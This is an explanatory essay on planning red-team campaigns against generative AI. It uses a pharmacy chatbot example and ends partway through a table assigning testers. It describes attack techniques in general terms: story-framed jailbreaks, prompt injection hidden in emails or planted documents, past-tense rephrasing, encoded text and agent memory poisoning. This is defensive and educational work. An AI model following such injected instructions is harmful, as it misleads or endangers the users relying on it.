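# Red-teaming generative AI when its uses cannot be listed in advance

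## What red-teaming is, and why testing generative AI has no natural end

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make a system behave harmfully or insecurely, in order to find its flaws before they hurt someone. Soldiers and computer-security specialists did it for decades before anyone applied it to generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video on request. The people who do this work, called a red team, may be the developer's staff, hired specialists or members of the public, and they may use other AI models to help. They type requests, upload files, plant instructions in web pages and write down what goes wrong. A campaign is one such effort with a set scope, team, budget and end date.

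No team testing a generative system can ever say it has tried everything, so every campaign ends when the money runs out.

### The basic terms

To illustrate most of the vocabulary, suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines.

The *model* is the trained network that turns a customer's words into a reply; the chain probably rents it from an AI company. The *system* is the whole product around the model: the chain's standing instructions, a filter that screens replies, and the stock database and leaflets that the assistant looks up. A *harm* is a bad effect on people or property, such as a customer taking two medicines that are unsafe together. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in the system that lets a harm happen. For example, the assistant might drop its warning whenever a customer mentions that a doctor has approved the combination. In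 *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of Microsoft's own testing, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) include ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident, as well as attackers. They think the accidental case is probably worse than the deliberate one when the harmful content is the same.

A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a customer might get help forging a prescription by presenting the request as part of a story. *Prompt injection* means giving a system instructions meant to override those it should follow. These are often hidden in a document or web page that the system reads, so the user may be the victim. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions to someone whose assistant summarises their email, and the summary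 then contains a malicious link. The attack works because language models often fail to separate instructions from the material they are processing.

The remaining terms concern scoring. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items scored the same way for every model, such as 500 questions about drug interactions with an answer key. The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure, such as a pharmacist reading transcripts. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. If the team makes 200 attempts and the pharmacist marks 12 as successful, the rate is 6%. A different 200 attempts, or a stricter pharmacist, could have given a different rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore distinguish the judge from the standard the judge tries to apply, and call the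 judge an often highly imperfect version of that standard.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, ran simulations for the American government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to attack classified computer systems as an enemy might, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon and the CIA set up red teams to challenge views widely held within their own ranks.

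Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

The term "red-teaming" has broadened. War games and simulated break-ins involve an enemy with an aim, but a team testing a chatbot may also look for slurs, stereotypes or bad medical advice, which can appear without an enemy. In interviews reported in *Organization Matters* (2025), people at outside contractors described red-teaming as simulated attack aimed at technical risks, while employees of technology companies described it as more interpretive work, concerned with how a system responds and how people are affected. Participants at a December 2024 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown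 University, generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though some red-teamers dispute this (CSET, 2025).

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), for a while gave the United States an official definition of AI red-teaming. It defined the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", most often done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Its examples of flaws included discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* that this was broader than the usual security definition and did not strictly require an attack. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected that the order did not specify which behaviours a team should look for,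 who should take part, what resources they should have, or how anyone should report the results. They also warned that invoking red-teaming loosely verges on security theatre.

President Trump revoked the order, and with it this definition, on January 20, 2025, as he confirmed to Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A new order in June 2026 provides for voluntary government testing of models within 30 days of their release, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*.

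### Penetration tests and benchmarks

The closest practice to red-teaming in computer security is the penetration test. According to *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, assessors "attempt to circumvent or defeat the security features of a system", typically under specific constraints. The target is therefore well defined. The client and the tester agree which security features to test, and it is usually clear whether the tester succeeded, for example in getting into the payroll database.

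Bullwinkel and colleagues describe traditional security flaws as usually reproducible, explainable and straightforward to grade for severity. When a model gives a seemingly harmful reply, the team may not know how likely the same prompt is to produce it again, why the prompt worked, what other prompts would work, or whether the reply is really harmful. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that a small code change often fixes a conventional flaw, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix.

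The contrast is one of degree. Sinha and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers consider unpatchable in general. They want the two fields to merge because an attacker targets the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI. That seems right but incomplete. The pharmacy chain would be foolish to skip an ordinary penetration test of its database, but such a test would not reveal that the assistant gives dangerous advice to a polite customer who has no intention of attacking it.

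Benchmarks are limited in a different way, because somebody wrote every item in advance. This makes it easy to compare models, but it confines the comparison to what Bullwinkel and colleagues call "preexisting notions of harm". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much benchmarks can miss. Researchers gave language models further training to make them sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

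Red-teaming takes far more human effort than benchmarking, and its results are harder to compare across models. But it can reveal kinds of harm that nobody had written a test item for. Once a team has described such a harm, someone can write items for it and add them to a benchmark.

### Why the work does not end

The most obvious reason is that there are too many possible inputs to test them all. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^50, or 10^250, different inputs exactly 50 tokens long, the length of a short paragraph. A machine that had tried a billion of these every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27. Testing each input once would not be enough either, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for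 gender stereotypes, it sent each prompt 50 times.

Still, most of those strings are gibberish that nobody will ever type, and ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test them all. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers accepts 2^128 different pairs, about 3 × 10^38. Programmers can check it without trying every pair because they can read the code, and arithmetic determines the right answer for each pair.

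Sampling helps when nobody can read the code. A random poll of 1,000 voters is about as precise in a country of 300 million as in one of 5 million. A tester could sample a model's inputs in the same way if they knew which inputs would arrive and in what proportions, and had a settled rule for which replies are failures. Chouldechova and colleagues include both requirements in their formal account of the attack success rate. They treat the rate as an estimate of a quantity that is undefined until someone specifies a distribution of attack goals and a criterion of success. A tester of a generative system usually has neither the distribution nor the criterion.

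The distribution is missing because other people choose the uses after release. The company that trained the pharmacy's model may never have heard of the pharmacy. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, which is much riskier. A small number of models now underlies products in healthcare, finance, education and elsewhere, and Bengio and colleagues conclude in the safety report that tests before release cannot anticipate every way the models might fail. They cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies. Testers cannot learn the pattern of use in advance because it does not yet exist; people will create it later, partly by discovering what the model is good for.

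There is no rule for what counts as a failure because harm depends on context. For example, the same frank account of how to fast for several days may suit an adult under a doctor's care and endanger a teenager with an eating disorder. Ideas of harm also differ between countries. Microsoft tested a model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well, even though the safety training had been in English only. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether people in another political or cultural setting would consider the same responses harmful.

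New abilities also bring new harms. Once models could persuade people and other software could give them a voice, Microsoft's team had to ask whether someone could automate a telephone scam from end to end. A precise rule for what counts as undesirable behaviour does not by itself solve the problem, because the rule may have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule against any reply that contains the word "hibiscus", which any judge could apply perfectly.

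These two gaps matter much more than the number of possible inputs. If the pharmacy's model were placed in a system that could only read incoming letters and send each to one of six departments, it would have as many possible inputs as before. But it would have only one use, and an error would be a letter sent to the wrong department. A team could sample last year's letters, measure the error rate and finish within a week. CSET suggests something similar for real exercises, closely restricting what a model can do instead of listing everything it must not do.

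The number of possible inputs still matters to some extent. Unlike a pollster, who takes a sample, an attacker searches for inputs that work and may need only one. A model may also respond differently to inputs with the same meaning. Bengio and colleagues write in the safety report that simple rephrasing, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense, can get it past a model's safety training, so a team cannot test one wording of a request and assume the model will handle the others safely.

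Change is another reason testing has no natural end. CSET describes the result of an exercise as a snapshot, which may differ next time because the model, its safeguards or the red team has changed. Repeating the same tests on a schedule is not enough, because the tests also become outdated. Larger models can read encoded text that smaller ones cannot, so attacks written in encoded text that were once useless may now work. AI agents take actions as well as producing text, so they directly affect the systems they connect to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that this produces distinct ways of failing. It also reports that new AI capabilities have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, and attackers can use such tools as readily as defenders.

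*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) found that success rates for prompt injection were declining as training methods improved, so an old figure may overstate the risk as easily as understate it. After red-teaming more than 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". They propose the more modest aim of making an attack cost more than it is worth.

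### The order of the work

A red-teaming campaign with limited money has to do its work in some order. The team first decides what to test and writes a threat model, which is a statement of who might cause which harm, and with what access, skill and effort. It then chooses the testers and decides what they may access and what instructions to give them. The testers work through the listed harms and then look for unlisted ones, while automated attackers search more widely than people can. Next, the team estimates what it has missed, which helps it decide when to stop, and how often failures will occur once the public is using the system. The developer fixes what it can and the team attacks again, both before and after release. The last step is to judge what the finished exercise shows about the system.

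## Deciding what to test first

A team with a few weeks and a handful of testers will leave most of a generative system unexamined, so what it tests first largely determines what it can find. Bullwinkel and colleagues, drawing on their work at Microsoft, recommend starting from possible harms rather than from lists of known jailbreaks, which are easy to find. A campaign that starts this way is more likely to find problems that matter outside the laboratory.

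### From impacts back to tests

For example, the team testing the pharmacy chain's assistant first writes down who could be worse off after a conversation, and how. A customer might take two medicines that are unsafe together, or a stranger might learn what someone else has been prescribed.

For each impact, the team then works back to its possible causes. The assistant might lack the information that the two medicines interact. It might have the information but omit the warning when the customer mentions a doctor's approval. It might rely on an outdated leaflet, or on a false one that somebody has planted in the leaflet store. All four lead to the same injury, but each needs a different test, and a team working from a list of jailbreaks would probably miss most of them.

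The next step is to drop tests for harms that the model lacks the ability to cause. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such a model "capability constrained". For example, a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of weapons chemistry may not need testing for help with chemical weapons. Testers should run a short trial before dropping a test, because developers do not always know what their models can do. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, and that OpenAI then built further evaluations around this ability.

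A model's limitations also create risks. For medicine, Ahmad and colleagues suggest examining limitations such as overconfident answers and invented citations, as well as capabilities. A model with too little chemistry knowledge to help a poisoner may also be unable to warn a patient of danger.

The team then considers where people will use the system. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, says the scope should depend on what the model can produce, who its known users are, and how they reach it. If many of the pharmacy's customers are parents of small children, the team tests doses by body weight earlier. OpenAI's priorities have also differed between products. They included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, while misleading pictures and stereotypes mattered more for the image generator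 DALL-E 3.

Finally, the team writes each target as a hypothesis that testing could contradict. The hypothesis should answer the question posed by Ahmad and colleagues, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" "Medical safety" is too vague to test or to answer that question. For the pharmacy, a usable hypothesis would be that a customer on blood thinners who asks about a common painkiller, and says that a doctor has approved it, will get a reply with no warning about bleeding. The risk is internal bleeding, it falls on the customer, and it comes from the assistant's own mistake. A tester can try the request in fifty wordings, and if the warning appears every time, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

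OpenAI's staff usually choose the initial list of areas to test, because they have seen the early evaluation results and know which abilities to expect. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. This order is sensible, but it lets the people who built the system decide where outsiders begin to look.

### Microsoft's scheme, and the users who mean no harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every attack or failure in five parts. The *system* is the model or product under test. The *actor* is the person the testers imitate. The *techniques* are the methods the actor uses, which Microsoft's team records in enough detail for others to repeat. The *weakness* is the vulnerability that makes the failure possible, and the *impact* is the result.

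In their email assistant example, the system is the assistant, the actor is the scammer and the technique is prompt injection. The weakness is the model's poor separation of instructions from other text. The immediate result is a malicious link in the summary, but the impact depends on what the link does if the victim clicks it. It might steal data or install harmful software.

Filling in the parts separately shows how a small change in the product changes the test. If the assistant could also send email, the actor, technique and weakness would be the same, but the scammer might no longer need the victim to click on anything, so the target should move up the list. The parts also point to different remedies. The developer could block this path by removing all links from summaries, but other attacks could still exploit the same weakness.

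The actor does not have to be hostile like the scammer. Suppose an office worker asks the assistant to summarize a long exchange about an invoice, in which the last message says not to pay. The summary leaves out that message, so she pays. The technique is ordinary use, and the weakness is that the assistant misses late corrections in long exchanges.

Microsoft's team considers ordinary users as well as attackers because most safety research assumes an attacker and so overlooks accidental failures. Ordinary users also far outnumber attackers. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has a million conversations a month, 200 of them attempts to break it. If half of those attempts succeed, they produce 100 failures. If ordinary customers meet a comparable failure once in 2,000 conversations, they will meet about 500 a month, and they are likely to believe what they read. Ofcom accordingly includes "ordinary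 use" among its common test scenarios, and mentions Google's AI Overviews, a search feature that told users eating rocks can be healthy.

Attackers are still an important concern. Someone who intends harm can look for the worst thing a system will do and then make it do that repeatedly, whereas people rarely trigger the worst behavior by accident.

### Settling the plan before testing

Feffer and colleagues compiled a bank of questions for planning, running and reporting a red-teaming exercise. Some only produce useful records, but the answers to the following ones can change the plan.

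- *Which version is under test, and which safeguards does it already have?* If the developer will add a filter next week, findings from the unfiltered model may be obsolete before anyone reads them. They are still useful if the aim is to learn what would happen should the filter fail.
- *Is the aim to illustrate a few vulnerabilities, to find a broad range, or to assess the risk of one?* The first may take an afternoon. The last may use the whole budget on a single question.
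- *Why does this vulnerability come before the others?* A team that can only answer that the tests were already available should look again at its list.
- *How much risk is acceptable?* If the team sets the threshold after seeing the results, it will be under pressure to set it just above them. In the six industry exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers found problematic behaviour every time, and no developer decided against release as a result.
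- *Do the testers' resources match the adversary's?* Thirty minutes of testing says little about an attacker who has a month. The team can then give the target more time, or restrict its conclusion to casual attackers.

Published procedures put these decisions into stages. Ofcom's procedure has four: assemble the team and set objectives, write attacks and enter them into the model, analyse the results, and act on them. Objectives may be open-ended or targeted. Ofcom suggests drawing targets from internal risk assessments, user complaints about earlier versions, and harms named in regulation.

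OWASP, a software security nonprofit, divides red-teaming into eight phases in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October. The phases are planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described them in July, when the text was still a draft. In reconnaissance, testers gather clues about the target, such as which family of models it uses. In attack surface mapping, they identify every point at which someone could reach or influence the system, and match known threats to those points to produce a test plan. In the persistence phase, they check whether an intrusion can outlast one chat session, for example by corrupting an AI agent's memory.

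Ofcom's stages suit a system whose main danger is what it might show users, and they do not separately cover an intruder who remains in the system. OWASP's stages suit a system that someone might break into and misuse. The pharmacy needs both, because its assistant gives advice and is connected to a database. OWASP's map of entry points is a useful check on working back from impacts, since it may reveal a path that nobody thought of when listing the harms. But a team that maps forty entry points still has to decide which to test first.

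Ofcom also gives a rare estimate of how much work it takes to test a single target. In its fictional case, a large social media service used mostly by children tests a new chatbot for content that promotes eating disorders. The work takes 12 people a total of 143 person-days. Preparation takes 43 of these (10 to assemble the team, 12 to set objectives and 21 to develop scenarios). Running the scenarios takes 55, analysis 30 and the report 15. Ofcom expects later exercises to take less work and says that smaller ones are possible. Even so, if each harm takes anywhere near this much work, a service facing a dozen serious harms cannot examine them all in depth.

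Sometimes the law prevents a team from testing what it ranks first. Producing or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the United Kingdom, so a company cannot simply try to make its model generate some. Ofcom reports that Thorn, a child-safety technology organisation, suggests testing related abilities separately and inferring the risk from the results.

### Ranking by expected harm

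A common way to order the list is by expected harm, which is how often a failure occurs multiplied by what it costs each time. As an illustration, suppose that failure A occurs once in a million conversations and costs 10,000 units of harm. Failure B occurs once in a thousand and costs 1 unit. Over a million conversations:

- A: 1 occurrence × 10,000 units = 10,000 units
- B: 1,000 occurrences × 1 unit = 1,000 units

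A therefore ranks first, although the team would meet B a thousand times as often.

Nobody knows how often A occurs. If its rate is below one in ten million, A causes less than 1,000 units of harm per million conversations, and B becomes the higher priority. Suppose the team considers three rates equally likely: one in 100 million, one in a million and one in 10,000. A then causes 100, 10,000 or 1,000,000 units of harm per million conversations. B is worse in the first case, but the average for A is about 337,000 units, more than thirty times the original estimate, almost entirely because of the highest rate. For this reason, uncertainty about a rare and severe failure will often raise its priority, even when it may well turn out to be the lesser problem.

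It also shows which test to run. If A occurred once in 10,000 conversations, 100,000 realistic test conversations would almost certainly reveal it. If none did, the average for A would fall to about 4,800 units, which is still five times the average for B, rather than 337 times. Distinguishing one in a million from one in 100 million would take millions of conversations, and by then the team might do better to spend its money elsewhere. This assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the judge notices the failure.

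Human testers cannot work at that scale. At ten conversations an hour, 200 hours yield 2,000 conversations, and A would probably not appear in them even at the highest of the three rates. The testers' time is better spent looking for the circumstances that cause A. A rate per conversation is also misleading when an attacker is trying to cause A deliberately. An input that customers would enter by chance once in a million conversations may work every time for someone who knows it, so the team should estimate how many people would try to cause A and how many of them would succeed.

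A team should sometimes work on a less harmful problem first because doing so removes more harm per hour. Suppose testers can pin down B in two hours and the developer can then fix it, which removes 500 units per million conversations for each hour of testing. A needs 100 hours, with a one-in-five chance of finding and removing the cause. At the original estimate of 10,000 units, each hour spent on A removes 20 on average. The team should deal with B first and then give A most of the remaining time.

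A more fundamental objection is that the sum counts 10,000 small annoyances as equal to one grave injury. Many people would disagree, particularly if the injury is a death. A team can account for this by setting a limit on the gravest harms that no number of small improvements can offset. Writing down the numbers is still useful, because a colleague can challenge "one in a million" more easily than "unlikely".

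### Dividing 200 hours

The table gives one way to divide 200 tester hours for the pharmacy's assistant. The risks and hours are invented, as an illustration.

| Target | Actor | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reply omits a warning about a dangerous combination or dose | Ordinary customer | 60 |
| False leaflet or web page changes the advice | Outside attacker | 35 |
| Assistant reveals another customer's prescriptions | Curious or hostile user | 30 |
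| Assistant helps to forge a prescription | Hostile user | 15 |
| Insulting or stereotyped replies | Ordinary customer | 10 |
| Reserve for exploratory testing | Anyone | 50 |

Allocating hours in strict proportion to expected harm would have been wasteful. Almost all of them would have gone to the first row, because estimates of harm can differ by factors of a hundred. A team usually learns more from its first ten hours on a target than from its sixth ten, and the estimates are too rough to justify ignoring the other targets. The forgery target gets few hours because a pharmacist who checks prescriptions could catch a forgery before it causes harm. An attack in encoded text gets none if a short trial shows that the model cannot read it.

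The team should commit only part of the 150 listed hours at the start, perhaps 100. If the first two days show that the assistant never reveals prescriptions but often treats false leaflets as true, the team can spend the remaining 50 on the leaflets. Feffer and colleagues found that some organisations already use early rounds to choose areas for later ones, while others ran a single round.

The last row sets aside hours for exploratory testing, which has no fixed list of target harms. In its online planning guide, Microsoft recommends listing the harms found in open-ended testing, giving that list to testers in later rounds, and adding any new harms they find. The pharmacy's team could use 15 of its 50 reserve hours before the testers see the ranked list, and the other 35 once they know the product. Somebody has to protect those 35 hours, because listed risks always seem to need another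 day of testing and it is hard to justify holding time for problems nobody has identified yet.

Ofcom and Ahmad et al. both describe open-ended testing, but neither says what share of a budget it should have, so a quarter is a judgement. A larger reserve is most justified when the system can do something new. While testing GPT-4o's spoken conversation, red-teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked, a failure that a list written for text chatbots is unlikely to have included. A larger reserve also makes sense when the system is meant for a broad public audience, or when the team has borrowed most of its ranked list from elsewhere.

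A smaller reserve for exploratory testing makes sense when a narrow product has years of complaints and incident reports, or when a grave known risk is still untested. Exploring for surprises is hard to justify if, for example, nobody has yet checked the dangerous drug combinations. The team's own record is the best evidence for how large the reserve should be. The next reserve should grow if the last two produced several serious findings that were on no list, and it can shrink if they produced only variants of known problems. Measuring how much of the space of possible failures the listed tests have covered is a separate and difficult task.

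### How the choice goes wrong

Many teams start from a standard harm taxonomy, a ready-made list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. This saves time and helps them avoid missing obvious harms, but it also fixes what counts as harm before testing begins. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Those who reused a collection generally adopted its definitions too. One interviewee considered a collection representative because it had examples from every category of a published taxonomy, but such a collection can still miss harms that the taxonomy leaves out.

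A large collection can hide the same problem. Another interviewee found that one widely used collection contained over 100 harmful actions, but most were rewordings of the same few. Most of the 22 interviewees were academics and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are weaker evidence of how companies choose their targets. But anyone who downloads a list faces a similar risk.

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) compared existing taxonomies, built one for financial services, and evaluated several systems meant to block harmful content. It found a "safety gap" between the general taxonomies and the risks that a specialised system faces. It recommends starting from a general taxonomy and adapting it to the people with something to lose. For the pharmacy, a general taxonomy might well include bad medical advice but would probably omit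 telling a diabetic customer that a branch has insulin when it has none.

Starting with no categories leaves room for surprises, but the result then depends more on who sorts the findings. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe one practitioner who fixed 22 categories before testing, and another who sorted real conversations into six types of risk afterwards. Combining a ranked list with a reserve keeps some of the benefits of both approaches.

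Another mistake is to test the model but not the product built around it. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming concentrates too much on models. They distinguish "micro-level" testing of the model from "macro-level" examination of the whole system throughout its life, from the first idea to retirement. At the earliest stage, macro-level examination includes asking whether the task needs AI and what the system must never be allowed to do. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an application that used AI to process videos. Its serious flaw, which no prompts aimed at the model alone would have found, was an outdated piece of conventional software that could have let an attacker reach internal resources.

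Developers who sell a model to thousands of customers have a good reason to test the model on its own, since they cannot examine products that do not exist yet, and removing a weakness from the model removes it from every product built on it. That reason does not apply to the pharmacy, which has information about its leaflets, database and customers that the developer lacks.

A third mistake is to choose whatever is easy to score. Nineteen of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed concentrated on single-turn tests, which consist of one request and one reply. These tests are easy to run by the thousand and easy to score, but they miss failures that develop over a conversation, such as the assistant dropping a warning when the customer keeps asking. One interviewee, whose data consisted mostly of illegal suggestions, called them the "most important and most straightforward"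 category. Of those two qualities, only importance is a reason to test a risk first.

Testers with limited time are also drawn to easy targets. Feffer and colleagues report that some kept returning to one area because harmful replies were easy to get there, while harder areas may have gone entirely untested. The wording of the team's instructions also affects which areas testers choose.

Easy targets have some advantages. A clear result is more useful than an argument about whether a reply was harmful, and an expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to fix failures that take more than 20 exchanges to produce, because ordinary users rarely go that far. A team can reasonably rank such a failure lower for that reason, but it shouldn't leave the failure off the list because a program can't score it. The team can keep ease of scoring from influencing the ranking by ranking its risks before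 anyone discusses scoring. It can then pay for a pharmacist's time where a high-ranked risk requires one. If it can't afford the pharmacist, it should name in its report the significant risks that it knowingly left untested, as Feffer and colleagues advise.

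## Choosing the testers, their access and their instructions

Two teams given the same targets and the same number of hours can find quite different failures, depending largely on who the testers are, which version of the system they can access and how their task is worded. The pharmacy chain could assign its 200 hours of testing to its own staff, outside specialists, people hired online or volunteers from the public. Each group would probably miss something that another would find.

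### Employees

In-house testers can start before anyone else. They can see versions of a model that the company would not show to outsiders, and they often know the engineers who will have to fix what they find. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest using them where legal problems or trade secrets prevent outsiders from doing the testing.

In-house testers may know the system too well, and they work for the people who want to release it. *Organization Matters*, based on interviews with 17 practitioners in China, describes both problems. One interviewee said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults that follow from the training, then run into the defences their colleagues prepared and become less creative.

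Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began only after the developers had built the software. At that stage, a serious finding means expensive rework and perhaps a late launch. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. In a government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

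Some organisations had reduced testing to checking a list. A risk-management expert who tested a government chatbot received four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether it would repeat any. That method will miss harmful replies that use none of the terms. An engineer at an online retailer explained minimal compliance by saying she expected regulators to leave her company alone as long as another company complied even less.

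These recollections come from a small, mostly young group, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. They show that such pressures exist, but not how common they are or whether they are as strong in other countries. A company can reduce these pressures by starting red-teaming while the design can still change, as *Organization Matters* recommends. It can also have the red team report to someone who is not responsible for the launch date.

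### Outside experts

Outside testers bring knowledge the developer lacks. Ahmad and colleagues describe scientists who examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could design biological experiments. Red-teamers testing DALL-E found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past its defences by describing harmless things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

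Hiring experts has drawbacks besides their fees. They may learn of an attack that would be dangerous if it spread, and early access to a model can give them an advantage over rivals in their own research or business. Ahmad and colleagues also expect suitable experts to become scarcer, because judging a more capable model's replies takes more knowledge. The experts may also not be fully independent, since the developer usually chooses them.

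Experts can also be poor stand-ins for ordinary users. One team in *Organization Matters* asked psychologists to help with a therapy chatbot. The psychologists' questionnaires worked well enough in a clinic, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them. The pharmacy should expect a similar problem, because a pharmacist who knows which medicines interact may never think to write as a customer who doesn't realise her cold remedy contains a painkiller.

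Microsoft set up an External Red Team Alliance in July 2026 to widen its pool of outside testers. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, finding many of the riskiest failures requires specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate. The alliance consists of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and a network of specialists who can join red-teaming exercises directly. One of the gifts was $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI*). The gifts are unrestricted, which helps protect the labs' independence but also means the labs don't have to test Microsoft products, so only the specialist network adds testers to a campaign.

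### Paid crowds

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented crowd of testers, which is also an early one. The 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models of the time. They received instructions to "make the AI behave badly" and a brief list of example topics. The attacks cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 each.

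Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so those who worked faster earned more per hour. Some reused a template asking for insults, changing only a word or two each time. About 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects their points of view.

Reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical conduct such as lying, and bullying. Attempts to draw out offensive language seemed to succeed less often than requests for advice on violence. This suggests that the testers favoured attacks that were easy to think of and quick to write, even when other attacks worked better.

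Nobody in the crowd tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the developers had trained them partly on Python programs. In informal tests, Anthropic staff found that one type of model would produce offensive material when asked to play a malevolent character, an attack missing from the crowd's data. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted whether workers who asked for dangerous chemistry could tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Even on ordinary topics, people often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

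The models in that exercise are long obsolete, but paying per attack still tends to produce many similar attacks. Paying by the hour removes the incentive to rush, though it does not by itself lead testers to try unfamiliar kinds of attack.

### Members of the public

A public exercise can reach people a developer would never think to hire. At DEF CON in 2023, attendees attacked models from leading AI companies. According to CyberScoop, the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems and suggested that building a red-teaming industry would be difficult. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) later sorted 3,883 of the conversations by subject. About a third fell into groups concerned mainly with passwords, personal and financial data, or mathematics, so a large crowd had again concentrated on a few subjects.

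*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three later exercises that took a more planned approach. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit organisation, ran them with public bodies in late 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join the first one online, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film guide reveal spoilers. Spoilers are a minor harm, but participants could recognise them without special training.

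The second exercise took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning for information security. The organisers chose its testers from the 30 highest scorers in the first exercise. Two teams attacked products that four owners had submitted, including a video generator and a system that answered questions from documents. They looked for six categories of risk from a list published by NIST and judged how useful the list was. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, around 40 researchers found 139 new ways to get past the safeguards in two days.

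A total of 139 is a lot for two days, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the testers made, how serious the failures were, and how many were variants of one another. Although the public was invited to test the system, the report that might have answered these questions never appeared, as one participant confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025).

The third exercise, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. It produced data that Kennedy and colleagues consider useful for building benchmarks. They argue that public exercises can correct the narrow outlook of in-house teams. This is plausible, but they give no failure counts for any of the three exercises and no comparison with an in-house team, and several of them were involved in the exercises they describe.

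A public exercise that admits only the top scorers to a second round keeps the skilled attackers but loses ordinary people who might have found a failure without trying. That makes sense when the aim is to imitate a determined enemy. NIST, whose AI centre helped to analyse a competition with the security company Gray Swan, values competitions for showing what dedicated adversaries can find, especially against models that already resist known attacks. Bug bounties offer a similar incentive after release by paying outsiders for each accepted finding.

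*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, asks about volunteers, "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" Organisers can partly address this question by telling participants what became of their findings.

The pharmacy can use more than one group of testers. The table assigns testers to the targets the team has already ranked. The figures are again invented for illustration.

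| Target | Hours | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing warning about a dangerous combination or dose | 60 | Outside pharmacists, 30; people who take several medicines, 30 |
| False leaflet or web page changes the advice | 35 | Outside security specialist |
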